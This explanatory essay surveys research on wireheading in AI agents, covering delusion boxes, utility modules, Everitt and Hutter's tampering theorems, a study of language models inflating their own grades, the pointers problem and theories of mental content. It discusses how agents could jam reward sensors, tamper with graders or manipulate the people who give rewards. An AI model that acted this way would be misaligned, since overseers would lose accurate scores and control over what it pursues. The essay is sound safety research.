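The knowledge-seeking agent gets more utility the more candidate environments it rules out, so it seeks observations it doesn't expect. It can't learn much from the output of a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue that the ideal version of this agent, which already knows its true environment, won't consistently use the box. They expect the learning version to behave similarly.

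Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge-seeking agent is interested in the whole environment, while the other three agents are inherently interested only in "some inner value". But the knowledge-seeking agent's utility is just the negative of the probability that its own prior assigns to its history, which seems as much an inner value as a reward reading is. It avoids the delusion box because faked observations happen to lower that value, so an agent can avoid deceiving itself without having a goal about the world.

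An agent that has wireheaded may still do harm. Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the code either stays intact or becomes a "simpleton" that always sets the box's output to 0. The best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact, because intact code is all it needs to keep receiving a reward of 1. It can still watch for threats because it only has to fake its reward, not its other observations. The goal-seeking agent has to replace all its observations, so it might first seek safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

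### Using a function and mentioning it

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Dewey argues that reinforcement learning in the real world can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this goal doesn't match human goals. He proposes an agent that applies a utility function directly to the futures it considers.

Suppose the maze agent contains a utility module, a piece of code that outputs 1 if the camera shows cheese and 0 otherwise. The agent could rewire the module to always output 1. A reward maximiser predicts that the rewired module will output 1, so it makes the change. Dewey's agent uses the current module to evaluate the future it predicts. In that future the camera shows a bare wall, so the current module outputs 0 and the agent has no reason to rewire it.

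Abram Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Scott Garrabrant, compares this to the philosophical distinction between using a word and mentioning it. "Cheese is yellow" uses the word "cheese" to talk about the food, while "'cheese' has six letters" mentions the word itself. Dewey's agent maximises the function in the utility module. The reward maximiser maximises "the function in the utility module", meaning whatever that description picks out later. If the contents of the module change, what the reward maximiser tries to maximise changes too.

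Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading, because changing how the agent uses the module solves it. A designer could instead punish the reward maximiser for tampering, or convince it that tampering is impossible, but would then be working against the agent's incentives indefinitely.

The hard problem arises when nobody can write down the utility function and put it in a module. If an agent is supposed to satisfy a particular person, the function is somewhere in that person, and the agent could make the person easier to satisfy. Demski thinks this is the same confusion of use and mention, except that the function is now outside the agent, and he doesn't know of a design change that would remove it.

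Even an agent that has its utility function can face the hard problem if the function is too difficult to compute. Demski imagines an AI whose goal is to do whatever an idealised human society would decide after long deliberation. The AI can't simulate this society, so it has to reason about what the society would conclude. But suppose the society would build a copy of the AI, and the copy could take control of the society's deliberations. The AI could then influence what its own goal is, and might choose something easy. Demski suggests that the AI should ignore how its actions affect its estimate of its utility function, and consider only their effects on the world.

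Dewey's agent is safe from changes to its module, but not from changes to the module's input, which is what the delusion box alters. If the agent hung a picture of cheese in front of its camera, its present module would give that future a score of 1, because the camera would show cheese. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also scores futures with a fixed function of its observations, and it uses the delusion box.

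### Utility computed on a model

To deal with the box, Hibbard proposes that the agent compute utility from its model of the environment, which it learns from its observations and actions. He arrived at the idea by thinking about his own motives. His dogs are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. He judges how they are doing from his mental model, so he wants to avoid delusions that would make the model inaccurate. Watching a film isn't such a delusion, because he knows it is make-believe and doesn't use it to update his beliefs about the real world.

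Hibbard works through two small examples. In one, the environment has three true-or-false variables that move through a repeating cycle of seven configurations, with a 1% chance at each step that one variable flips. The agent sees two of the variables and gets utility 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite what it sees, which serves as its delusion box. The agent leaves its observations alone because overwriting them wouldn't improve its guesses, and it would lose track of the cycle after the next random flip. In the other example, the agent directly observes the variable it has to guess, which keeps its value for four steps and is then redrawn at random. An agent that leaves its observations alone can guess the next value correctly 87.5% of the time, against 50% for one that overwrites them.

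These agents avoid the box because they need information. Hibbard points out that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need observations and so would place no extra value on keeping them. He also says he has shown his result only by example and hasn't proved it for a broad class of agents.

Hibbard's examples show how to avoid one kind of self-deception, but they don't settle whether the agent's goal refers to the world or to its own representations. Hibbard notes that the variable in his utility function is in the agent's model, not in the environment, so the goal might look representation-directed. But the agent calculates that variable's probabilities from its whole history, including its decision to overwrite its observations, and it can't alter the history or the calculation. The overwritten observations therefore don't mislead it, and an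 agent with either kind of goal would refuse the box. The two readings agree here, as they did at the fork.

Hibbard also considers whether an agent might change its utility function to one that rewards self-deception. He proves that it won't if it modifies itself only for a strict improvement and the environment can't read or write its program. Like Dewey's agent, it judges the change by its current utility function. Hibbard's 2013 note gives a human parallel. He doesn't take up methamphetamine because he can predict that it would stop him from valuing his health and relationships, which he cares about now.

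Demski counts this as a solution to the easy version of the delusion box problem. An agent with a model-based utility function knows that the contents of the box aren't real, so it has no reason to plan to enter, and it would assign no utility to being inside as long as it knew it was there. The hard version arises because nobody can give an agent a perfect model of the world, so the agent may be able to fool itself in ways that its model counts as real success.

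Hibbard responds to worries about inaccurate models by arguing that agents with such models will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. In his example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This is true, but it doesn't fully address Demski's concern. Mistaking the pistol is an accident, whereas an agent that searches many plans for the one with the highest predicted utility will tend to find fakes whose utility its model overestimates.

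Another difficulty with Hibbard's method is that the designer has to specify the valued quantity, for example as "John Smith is healthy", before the agent has learned its model. The specification then has to match some structure in the model the agent learns, and it may match nothing or the wrong thing.

### Splitting the state in two

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives a short formal version of Hibbard's argument and shows where it can fail. Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter that his utility functions differ in spirit from theirs, but they think a similar argument applies to both. In their model, the agent takes one action, which leads to a state of the environment. A principal, such as a chess judge, looks at the state and issues a true reward. The agent sees only the reward its sensor reports, which may differ from the true reward if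 the agent has tampered with the sensor.

Everitt and Hutter divide the state into two parts. The *task part*, w, is everything about the world except the corruption of the sensor, so it includes the chess position. The *sensor-corruption part*, d, is a function that turns the true reward into the reported one. If the sensor is working, d leaves the reward unchanged, and if the agent has jammed the sensor at 1, d turns every reward into 1. Everitt and Hutter call the task part the "inner state", which is confusing here because the chessboard is outside the agent.

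An agent with utility function u scores an action a by its expected utility, the sum over all states of the state's probability given a, B(w, d | a), times its utility. Their Theorem 22 concerns utility functions that depend only on the task part, so that u(w, d) = u(w). In that case

V(a) = Σ B(w, d | a) × u(w) = Σ B(w | a) × u(w).

The first sum runs over every combination of w and d. For each w, the utility is the same whatever d is, so summing the probabilities over d gives the probability of w. The score therefore doesn't depend on the corruption, so the agent has no incentive to deceive itself.

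This agent has no incentive to tamper, but that doesn't give it a reason to avoid tampering. If two actions lead to the same chess position and one of them also breaks the sensor, the agent is indifferent between them. It would care only in a longer game where it needed the sensor later, as in Hibbard's examples. The theorem also relies on the agent's own probabilities, so it gives no protection if the agent's model classifies some kind of tampering as belonging to the task part.

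Example 23 describes a utility function over states that strongly encourages self-deception. The utility of a state is its true reward passed through d. This is a legitimate function of the state, because d is part of the state. But it gives the maximum value to every state in which the sensor is jammed at the maximum, regardless of what is on the board, so an agent that pursues it will behave just like a reward maximiser.

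Theorem 25 covers utility functions that depend slightly on the corruption. If tampering with the sensor can never change the utility of a state by more than a small number ε, then the expected utility of every action is within ε of what it would be if only the task part counted. The maze can illustrate all three results. Suppose the agent can either go right, where it has a 0.9 chance of finding cheese and its sensor stays intact, or stay at the fork and jam its sensor at 1.

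| What the utility function depends on | Score for going right | Score for jamming the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Only the task part | 0.9 | 0 |
| The sensor's reading, as in Example 23 | 0.9 | 1 |
| The task part, plus up to 0.05 for a jammed sensor | 0.9 | at most 0.05 |

The agent in the last row goes right. It will jam the sensor only if doing so loses it less than 0.05 in expected cheese. That is reassuring at the fork, but less so in a dead end with no cheese in reach, where every other option scores 0 and jamming the sensor is the best one left. Everitt and Hutter's results also cover only one action and one reward. If an agent added up its utility over 100 steps and the same bound applied at each step, a permanently jammed sensor could be worth as much as 5, more than a single piece of cheese. So it matters how large ε is in a real network, and finding out would require measuring it.

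Everitt and Hutter tentatively suggest a way to keep ε small. The utility function could score every short stretch of the agent's state representation by the same rule and add up the scores, much as someone might care equally about happy people wherever they live. A delusion box that took up only a small part of the representation would then contribute little to the total. This would work only if the layout of the representation resembled the layout of the world, and they leave the question of whether that is plausible to further research.

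### Agents that are still learning what to value

Theorem 22 assumes that the agent already has a suitable utility function. Everitt and Hutter were mainly interested in agents that have to learn one, which is closer to Demski's hard problem. Dewey also proposed such an agent. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, Dewey's agent has a probability distribution over possible utility functions, which it updates based on its observations and actions. When it considers a possible future, it weights the utility functions by the probabilities they would have if that future came about.

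That detail can create an incentive to tamper with the evidence, as a chess example from Everitt and Hutter shows. The agent can either reach a neutral position or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one under which losing is worth 1. The neutral position is worth 0 under both. Given the agent's current beliefs, the expected utility of losing is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it should choose the neutral position.

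But if the agent lost on purpose and jammed its reward sensor at 1, it would observe a reward of 1 in a lost position. It would take this as proof that losing is good, and so would value the lost position at 1. Because the agent foresees this, it chooses to lose. Everitt and Hutter prove that, in their setting, an unconstrained value learner of this kind scores every action exactly as a reward maximiser would.

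Their remedy is to restrict which actions the agent may take. An action is allowed only if, for every state it might lead to, the agent's probability for each sensor reading equals its probability that the true utility function assigns that reward to the state. Jamming the sensor and losing breaks the rule, because the agent is certain the sensor will read 1 but gives only a 1/3 probability to losing being worth 1. When an action obeys the rule, the agent's average later belief about the utility function equals its present belief. The same balance made the two readings agree at the fork, but here a designer imposes it, and it applies to beliefs about value. Under the rule, the agent scores each future by its present beliefs about value, as Demski recommended for the AI that could influence its own goal, but it can still learn from the rewards it receives.

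Everitt and Hutter tested this with a toy experiment. There were 20 states, each combining one of five task parts with one of four sensors: one that worked, one that reversed the sign of the reward, one that always read −3 and one that always read 3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3, and an agent could move directly to any state. The reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor always read 3. The constrained value learner had 10 candidate utility functions and worked out their probabilities from two states where the sensor was known to work. Under most settings, the actions open to it led only to states with a working sensor.

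Everitt and Hutter wrote both agents' decision rules directly, so the experiment confirms that the rules behave as proved. It isn't evidence about what goals a trained agent would have. It also doesn't test the agent in Theorem 22, which starts with a fixed utility function and needs no constraint.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) comes closer to trained systems. It analyses when an agent rewarded on a proxy will do better by controlling the measurement than by doing the task, and then tests language models that grade their own work. The models inflated their grades when the grades determined their reward. Because the self-grading process was the same in every condition, control over the reward seems to have been a cause of the inflation. But inflated grades alone don't show that a model predicted a higher reading and valued it.

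The constraint also doesn't help if the agent's candidate utility functions include the one from Example 23. That function always agrees with the reported reward, whether or not the sensor is working, so no series of rewards can be evidence against it. Everitt and Hutter hope that an agent would give such functions a low enough prior probability to avoid the problem.

### Altered observations and altered memories

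An agent can wirehead even if its utility function ranges over states of the world instead of rewards, because its sensors are part of the state, as Example 23 shows. Its memory is also part of the state, so the utility function can assign value to what the memory contains, for example to "the cell that stores my credence reads 0.99".

Everitt and Hutter's split doesn't separate that goal from the goal of being at the cheese. Their sensor-corruption part covers only the reward sensor, so the memory cell and the cheese both fall into the task part. An agent that valued only the contents of the cell would satisfy the condition of Theorem 22. It would have no incentive to corrupt its reward sensor for its own sake, but it would overwrite the cell. To prevent this, a designer would also have to separate the agent's memory from the rest of the state and choose a utility function that doesn't depend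 on that memory.

In *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, Xu and Hubinger note that "wireheading" covers two things. An agent that values its observations will alter them, but typically not its internal states. An agent that values its internal states might alter them directly, and might also change its observations to produce the states it wants. Xu and Hubinger doubt that wireheading is a natural category. An agent that values only its own actions can get what it wants without affecting anything else, and it seems wrong to say either that it is wireheading or that it isn't.

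The maze agent's case is more complicated because its internal variable is a credence. A happy mood might survive the knowledge that a virtual reality caused it, but a fake that the agent remembers setting up won't raise its credence. Three versions of the agent therefore respond differently to two offers: a picture of cheese to hang in front of its camera, and the switch that sets its credence to 0.99.

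| What the agent values | The picture | The switch |
|---|---|---|
| What its camera shows | Hangs it up | Has no use for it |
| Its later credence that it is at the cheese | Has no use for it, if it expects to remember hanging it | Flips it |
| Being at the cheese | Has no use for it | Has no use for it |

Offering the picture distinguishes an agent that values its observations from the other two, but only the switch can tell apart an agent that values its representations and one that values the world. Without the switch, a representation-directed agent could still hang up the picture if it could then delete its memory of doing so.

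## What an agent's internal variables stand for

A designer who writes an agent's model by hand, as Hibbard did, also decides what each variable stands for, but nobody decides this for a trained network. Its cheese variable is a pattern of activity that a researcher has labeled, perhaps wrongly. The pattern might stand for the cheese, for a patch of yellow in the picture of the maze, or for nothing in particular. Unless something inside the agent stands for the cheese, the agent can't want the cheese, and an edit can't mislead it about where the cheese is.

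### The pointers problem

Wentworth uses the term "pointers problem" for the general difficulty of saying what in the world, if anything, the latent variables in an agent's model correspond to. *The Pointers Problem* develops it using an ideal decision-maker to represent a human whom an AI is trying to help. But the argument applies to any agent that has a model and values something in it, including the maze agent.

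Most of the variables in a person's model are latent. People infer trees, cars and other people from light and sound, and the evidence never settles everything about them. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

People's values depend on these latent variables. People care about their friends and hardly at all about how many photons reach their eyes. They don't care directly about fundamental physics either, since people had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields.

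People care about the true values of the variables, not just their own estimates, as with the name on the plaque that leaves the solar system. But a variable may have no true value if the person's model is wrong about what exists. Wentworth imagines someone who cares whether ghosts are actually happy, not just whether he thinks they are. If there are no ghosts, their happiness has no true value. So we have to look past the person's estimate to the world, even though the thing being estimated may be defined only inside the person's model. To solve the pointers problem, we would have to say which functions of which variables in the environment, or in another agent's model, correspond to the person's latent variables, and what makes something a correspondence.

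Wentworth's other main case shows why an AI can't simply use the estimates. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. The person would much prefer the same world without the genocide, but the pictures don't show it, so they rank the two worlds about equally. When pictures do show mass graves, they are probably pictures of news broadcasts, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may then learn that people dislike atrocities in the news, and try to keep atrocities out of the news. Wentworth notes that we can only say the AI has served the person's estimate of their values at the expense of their real values if those real values exist, which the ghost case puts in doubt.

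Many variables seem to match something in the world. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an alien with a very different model could still discover that examining one tree gives information about others. The cheese in the maze is more like a tree than a ghost, because it appears in every maze and predicts where the reward will be. But the usual test of a model is how well it predicts observations, and a network could pass that test with variables that correspond only roughly to cheese.

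Demski thinks people discussing Wentworth's essay often treat several problems as one. One is that people can't evaluate whole worlds, so someone has to define what they would value if they could. Another is that behaviour can fit more than one set of values, as it does at the fork. A third is that an AI told to serve a person's values may change the person. He thinks the essay is mostly about a mismatch of *ontologies*, meaning the kinds of things that two models treat as existing.

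His example is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI had only the detailed account of these phenomena, and people couldn't understand it. People want depression gone, but the AI's model has no variable for it. Wentworth suggests looking for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski replies that there may be no good translation, and that the AI should instead use models that people have reason to think track depression better than they do themselves, much as they might trust an outstanding psychiatrist. He adds that the AI's estimate has to correlate with the truth about depression, as people conceive of it, because an AI that aimed only to match people's own estimates could do so by fooling them.

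### When the agent replaces its model

An agent's goal can also stop referring to anything if the agent learns a better model than the one in which the goal was defined. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. He imagines an agent trained in classical physics whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the motion of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model that doesn't mention atoms, the goal no longer refers to anything in its model, and the agent can't plan until it reinterprets the goal.

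De Blanc proposes a way to translate a utility function from an old model to a new one. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each state determines the probabilities of what the agent observes. One translation assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old one, and a second does the reverse. De Blanc chooses the pair that lets each model simulate the other as well as possible. Converting a state from the new model to the old, predicting the effect of an action there and converting the result back should give nearly what the new model predicts directly. The two models' predictions about observations should also agree.

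He tried this on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor with four cells and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. A computer search from ten random starting points found a translation that matches each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. The new second cell matches the old second, the new fourth matches the old third, and the new middle cell is split almost evenly between the old second and third. The agent's goal therefore becomes standing at the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as one would hope.

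Other goals carry over less neatly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same translation would give utility 1 to the second cell of the new corridor and 0.503 to the middle one. The 0.503 is an artefact of the translation, and the old goal doesn't determine whether reaching the middle cell should count as half a success. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also only relates one model to another, so it would work just as well if both models were wrong about the corridor.

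An agent could avoid these crises by valuing only its observations, because the set of possible observations stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers want effects in the environment, and the agent might manipulate any signal that stands in for them. A representation-directed goal would also be vulnerable to these crises, because the representation belongs to the old model. If further training reorganised the network until nothing in it tracked cheese, an agent that wanted the variable "I am at the cheese" to be true would lose its goal.

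One reply is that these crises will rarely matter much. Only a few of a person's values depend on a belief in ghosts. When the person learns that there are none, those values stop affecting what they do, but others, such as protecting their family, continue to guide them. Someone could design a mind whose values nearly all depend on one variable that turns out to stand for nothing, but there isn't much reason to expect such a mind.

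This seems right about the ordinary believer in ghosts. Demski describes a harder case, in which pleasing the ghosts of one's ancestors is central to a whole morality and underlies honesty, diligence and not killing relatives. Such a person would adjust somehow after learning that the ghosts don't exist, but beforehand they might not trust the adjustment. The maze agent is closer to this person because it has only one goal and everything depends on one variable, though it has the advantage that the cheese, unlike the ghosts, exists.

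### Calling an edit a false belief

The pointers problem affects how we describe belief edits. In the invented example in the first section, we described the experimenter as having misled the agent about where the cheese was. That description assumes the edited variable stands for the actual cheese.

Papineau explains in *Teleosemantics* that any representation divides the possibilities into those that make it true and those that don't. Whether it is true depends partly on the world and partly on its content, which is what it represents to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a belief that today is sunny. A cold, bright day would make this belief true, but if the same mental state were a belief that today is hot, that day would make it false.

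After the edit, the agent's variable has the value it normally has when the cheese is on the right. The cheese is on the left, so if the variable stands for the cheese's position, the agent has a false belief. But the variable might instead stand for the position of a yellow patch in the picture, or for a pattern in one of the network's early layers. The edit is made after those layers, so it doesn't change the cheese, the patch or the pattern, and the edited variable doesn't match any of them. The agent turns right whichever of the three the variable stands for. The variable might even work as an instruction to head right, which the agent can fail to follow but which can't be false.

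The edit can show that the variable guides the agent's choice, but it can't prove that the variable stands for the cheese. Saying that the agent went right because it was mistaken about the cheese already assumes that the variable is about the cheese. The probe doesn't help either, because the yellow patch was on the right in exactly the same mazes as the cheese. If the researcher had trained the probe with the label "yellow patch on the right" instead of "cheese on the right", the result would have been identical.

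### Causes and information

Philosophers have several accounts of what makes a mental state stand for one thing and not another. The simplest is that a state stands for whatever causes it. The Encyclopedia illustrates the flaw with someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. If "cat" states stand for whatever causes them, then they stand for cats or crumpled paper, and the person has made no mistake. On this account, the maze agent's variable would stand for cheese on the right or an experimenter's edit, so it would be true even when an experimenter had edited it.

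Fred Dretske's account allows an internal state to misrepresent the world. On this account, one kind of event indicates a state of affairs if, under local conditions, the event never happens without that state of affairs. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, but in Dretske's example it would no longer do so if people started making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels started to ring them. An internal state represents what it has the function of indicating. Evolution or learning gives it this function by recruiting it to indicate that thing and to cause a movement.

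This fits the maze agent fairly well. Training strengthened the connections between the variable and the agent's moves because the variable carried information about where the cheese was. Editing the variable produces the signal in circumstances that played no part in its recruitment, as when a squirrel rings the doorbell, so the edited variable misrepresents the cheese. Dretske's "never" is harder to satisfy, because the network's early estimates of the cheese's location would often have been wrong during training. If so, the variable never strictly indicated anything.

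### Function and history

Ruth Millikan's account allows a representation to be unreliable. She calls the systems that use a representation its consumers. On her account, the representation stands for whatever had to be true for it to help its consumers do their job in the past. When something small and dark moves past a frog's eyes, an internal signal makes the frog snap at it. Snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food where they snapped, so on this account the signal means that there is frog food there, even if it was often wrong.

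In the maze agent, the consumers are the later layers that choose a move. Their use of the variable earned reward only when it matched the cheese's actual position. On this account, the variable stands for the cheese's position, and the edit makes it false.

Karen Neander bases a representation's content on what evolution selected the system that produces it to respond to. Neither frogs nor toads can detect nutrition directly. A toad's prey-detecting cells respond to a strip of cardboard that moves like a worm and don't respond to food that lacks a worm's shape and movement. On her account, the signal means something like "small, elongated thing moving lengthwise". The maze agent's variable would similarly stand for the position of something that looks like the cheese in training. After the edit it is still false, because nothing on the right looks like the cheese. But if someone put a yellow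 block there, the variable would be true on Neander's account and false on Millikan's.

Paul Pietroski illustrates the dispute with a story about creatures called kimu, which are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. The kimu with the mutation enjoy this state, and climb the nearest hill each morning to see the red sunrise or red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's account, the brain state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction, and she accepts this consequence. Pietroski thinks it obviously means red, since the kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them.

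Both accounts were designed for evolved animals. Nicholas Shea's account covers learning directly and also allows for functions that come from design. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a system represents when it produces an outcome across a range of inputs and conditions, when selection, learning or a contribution to survival has stabilised that outcome, and when the system's internal parts stand in useful relations to features of the environment. An agent trained to reach cheese in thousands of mazes, using internal activity that correlates with the cheese's position, seems to meet all three conditions. Critics object that the conditions are too easy to meet.

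If content depends on history, as these accounts hold, two networks with identical weights could have variables that stand for different things. If training produced one network and a random-number generator happened to produce the other, they would behave identically in every maze and respond identically to every edit. But the random network's cheese variable would have no function and so would stand for nothing. Some philosophers avoid this result by defining function without reference to the past. Bence Nanay, for example, says that a function depends on what would contribute to an organism's fitness, though others have heavily criticised this view. On a historical account, researchers can't determine what a variable refers to from activations alone, and also need to know about the network's training. They can keep a complete record of that training, whereas biologists have no such record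 of a frog's evolution.

### Best interpretation

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that we ascribe beliefs and desires to an agent to make sense of its behaviour as a whole. On a view like this, a variable stands for whatever the most sensible interpretation of the agent assigns to it.

After the edit, the maze agent goes right, finds the dead end empty, turns round and tries the other branch. This makes good sense if the variable was a belief about the cheese, but less if it was an instruction to head right, because the agent would then have had no reason to turn round. The belief interpretation therefore supports calling the edited agent mistaken, but it relies on everything the agent did afterwards as well as its first turn.

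Dennett and Davidson's approach, though, assigns beliefs and desires together. Here it can show what the variable stands for without showing whether the agent's goal refers to the world or to its own internal representations, because an agent with either kind of goal would turn round.

### How far out the content lies

The frog's signal raises two separate questions. The first is whether it represents the fly as a fly, as food, or as a small dark moving thing. Millikan and Neander disagree about this, but both assume that the signal is about the object in front of the frog. The second question is why the signal isn't about the pattern that light from the fly produces on the frog's retina, since that pattern triggers the signal.

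Philosophers call this the distality problem, because the content we expect is distal, meaning far from the signal in the chain of causes. Accounts based on function face this problem because evolution selected the frog's visual system both for responding to flies and for responding to the retinal patterns through which it detects them. Dretske raised the problem with bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which in their part of the ocean is also down, away from oxygen that would kill them. Someone holding a bar magnet above the bacteria can draw them up into the oxygen. The magnets have then made an error if they represent the direction of oxygen-free water, but not if they represent the direction of the local magnetic field.

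Neander argues that the frog's visual system responds to the retina as a means of responding to the fly, and never the other way round, so its signal represents the fly. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, argues that this fails even on her own account. In one of his cases, toads need potassium and hunt insects that turn red after eating it. Responding to red is a means of responding to potassium, so by Neander's rule the toad's visual signal would represent potassium, which is a more distant cause than she thinks perception represents.

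Schulte's own answer uses perceptual constancy, the ability to keep track of a stable feature while sensory input changes. A toad's cells respond to an object 1 cm high whether it is far away and covers 2° of the toad's visual field or close up and covers 32°. The signal stands for the object because the object, unlike any particular retinal pattern, is present every time the cells fire in normal conditions.

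One objection is that the combination of all the retinal patterns, "pattern 1 or pattern 2 or pattern 3" and so on, is also present every time. Schulte rules this out by requiring the content to be the most natural, or least disjunctive, of the normal causes. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, thinks the requirement is ad hoc and prefers an earlier answer from Dretske. Suppose an animal can detect snakes by sight or by sound and can learn new signs of a snake, such as a smell. The list of inputs that might set off its snake signal is open-ended, so the signal can't stand for that list. Barry Loewer had objected that the list closes when the animal dies and stops learning. Garson replies that the animal had a mechanism for responding to whatever signs it learned, and never one for responding to that list in particular. Schulte has since argued that Garson's alternative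 fails on empirical grounds and has trouble with functions that change over time.

Loewer's objection applies to a trained network much earlier, because its weights stay fixed once training ends. From then on, a definite (though enormous) set of pictures turns its cheese variable to "right". Garson's reply could still work if we count training as the process that recruited the signs.

Another criticism of Schulte's argument can be used directly as advice about training. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, points out that the input must actually have varied while selection was giving the signal its function, and that the ability to cope with varied input isn't enough. If every ancestor of an animal had lived under the same light, one pattern of light would have been present as reliably as the object, and constancy couldn't distinguish the two.

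Suppose the maze agent always sees the whole maze from above, at the same scale and in the same colours. Cheese on a given square then always produces the same yellow pixels in the same place. The agent may never have needed constancy to find it, and Schulte's argument gives no reason to prefer the cheese to the pixels. An agent that walks around with a camera is different. The cheese looks large or small, bright or dim, and may be half hidden by a wall, so only its position stays constant. Researchers who want a variable that stands for the cheese would do well to train the agent on varied views. (In a simulated maze, the cheese is itself an entry in the program's memory, which determines both the picture and the reward. That entry is the relevant world state.)

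Balthazar doesn't think that variety solves the problem completely. The light reaching an eye depends on the surface, the lighting and whatever lies between, so a white object in dim light can send the eye as much light as a grey one in bright light. From such details, he argues that some nearby cause would still be common to every normal case. Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that newer accounts based on information also place content at the wrong distance. Frances Egan, in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, doubts that any account based on information or function makes content as determinate as people assume it is. But choosing between the cheese and a yellow patch may not require such precision. If varied training and later tests show that a variable follows the cheese when its appearance changes, it is reasonable to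 call an edit to that variable a false belief, even if philosophers can't agree on why.

### What the variable stands for and what the agent wants

Even if we knew that the variable stood for the actual cheese, we wouldn't know whether the agent wanted the cheese or wanted the variable to read high. In a discussion with Wentworth, one critic imagined explaining human happiness to an alien until both agreed on exactly what the word refers to. The alien might still not care about happiness. Likewise, an agent can have a variable that stands for being at the cheese but value only the variable's reading.

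Accounts of content offer less help with goals, because the literature has concentrated on belief-like states, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* acknowledge. Papineau, one of the exceptions, holds that a desire is for whatever effect led selection to favour it. Training rewarded the maze agent for reaching the cheese, and the agent would have received no reward in an empty dead end, even if an internal variable had been "true" there. The agent's desire would therefore be for the cheese, and its goal would be world-directed.

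This settles the matter too easily. As the Encyclopedia points out, a person might want sex and not babies, even if babies are what mattered to selection. Similarly, an agent might want its variable to read "true" even though training rewarded it for finding cheese. If an account of desire makes that impossible, it excludes representation-directed goals by definition, but this doesn't change whether an agent would flip the switch at the fork.

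The offers from the previous section, a picture of cheese for the camera and a switch that raises the agent's credence, help distinguish what the agent's variable refers to from what the agent wants. Suppose the variable holds the agent's credence either that it is at the cheese or only that its camera shows a cheese-like patch. Suppose also that the agent expects to remember what it does.

| What the variable stands for | Agent wants that thing | Agent wants the variable to read high |
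|---|---|---|
| Being at the cheese | Refuses both | Flips the switch, has no use for the picture |
| A cheese-like patch on camera | Hangs the picture, has no use for the switch | Accepts either |

If a researcher offered only the switch and the agent left it alone, the researcher could infer that the agent doesn't simply want a high reading, but not that it wants cheese. An agent that wants a yellow patch in front of its camera would also leave the switch alone.

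## Which kind of goal training favours

Training rewarded the maze agent whenever it reached the cheese and never offered it the picture or the switch. The agent would have collected the same rewards whether it wanted the cheese, a yellow patch on its camera, a high internal reading or the reward itself. We therefore can't tell from the training record which goal the agent has, but the training process might still make some of these goals more likely than others.

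### Why no reward counts against wanting reward

No series of rewards can be evidence against a utility function that values reported reward, so Everitt and Hutter hoped such functions would start with very little weight.

How much a low starting weight helps depends on how often the reward is wrong. Suppose a learner begins by thinking it 1,000 times likelier that it should value cheese than that it should value reported reward. While rewards arrive exactly when the agent reaches cheese, both hypotheses fit perfectly and the odds stay at 1,000 to 1. Now suppose a bug gives a reward in an empty dead end. The reported-reward hypothesis fits this reward perfectly, while the cheese hypothesis, which allows for occasional bugs, gives it a probability of 1%. Each such bug multiplies the odds in favour of reported reward by 100, so after two bugs the learner favours reported reward by 10 to 1.

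Demski makes a similar argument about trained networks, which needn't contain a list of candidate utility functions. He agrees that Dewey was wrong to suggest that reinforcement-learning agents seek reward by definition. But he worries that if a network comes to care about whatever process produces its rewards, training can't penalise it for doing so, because an accurate model of that process will predict the rewards at least as well as any rival model of similar quality.

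A designer could add training examples in which the agent gets a chance to tamper with its reward circuitry and receives more reward for declining. Demski points out that this would still leave the agent free to manipulate the person who gives the rewards.

### The task, the score and the agent's own representation

"Reward" can be used without distinguishing three things an agent might pursue. The first is the task outcome, such as being at the cheese. The second is the score a grader records, whether the grader is a person, a program that runs tests, or another model. The third is the agent's own internal representation, such as its credence that it is at the cheese.

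The score, like the cheese, is outside the agent, so an agent that tampers with its grader to get a higher score may have a world-directed goal, though not the one its designers wanted. An agent with that goal would have no use for a switch that only made it believe its score was high. An agent that wants a high credence that it is at the cheese would flip the switch at the fork, but would have reason to tamper with the grader only if it expected the recorded score to affect its later beliefs.

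Demski's argument applies to goals about the score, but it is much weaker for goals about internal representations. If the training maze had contained the switch, an agent that wanted a high credence would have flipped it and stayed at the fork. The grader would have found no cheese there and given the agent nothing, so training would have made flipping less common. If the maze had instead let the agent change the grader's records, an agent that wanted a high score would have done so and received full marks, so training would have made tampering more common.

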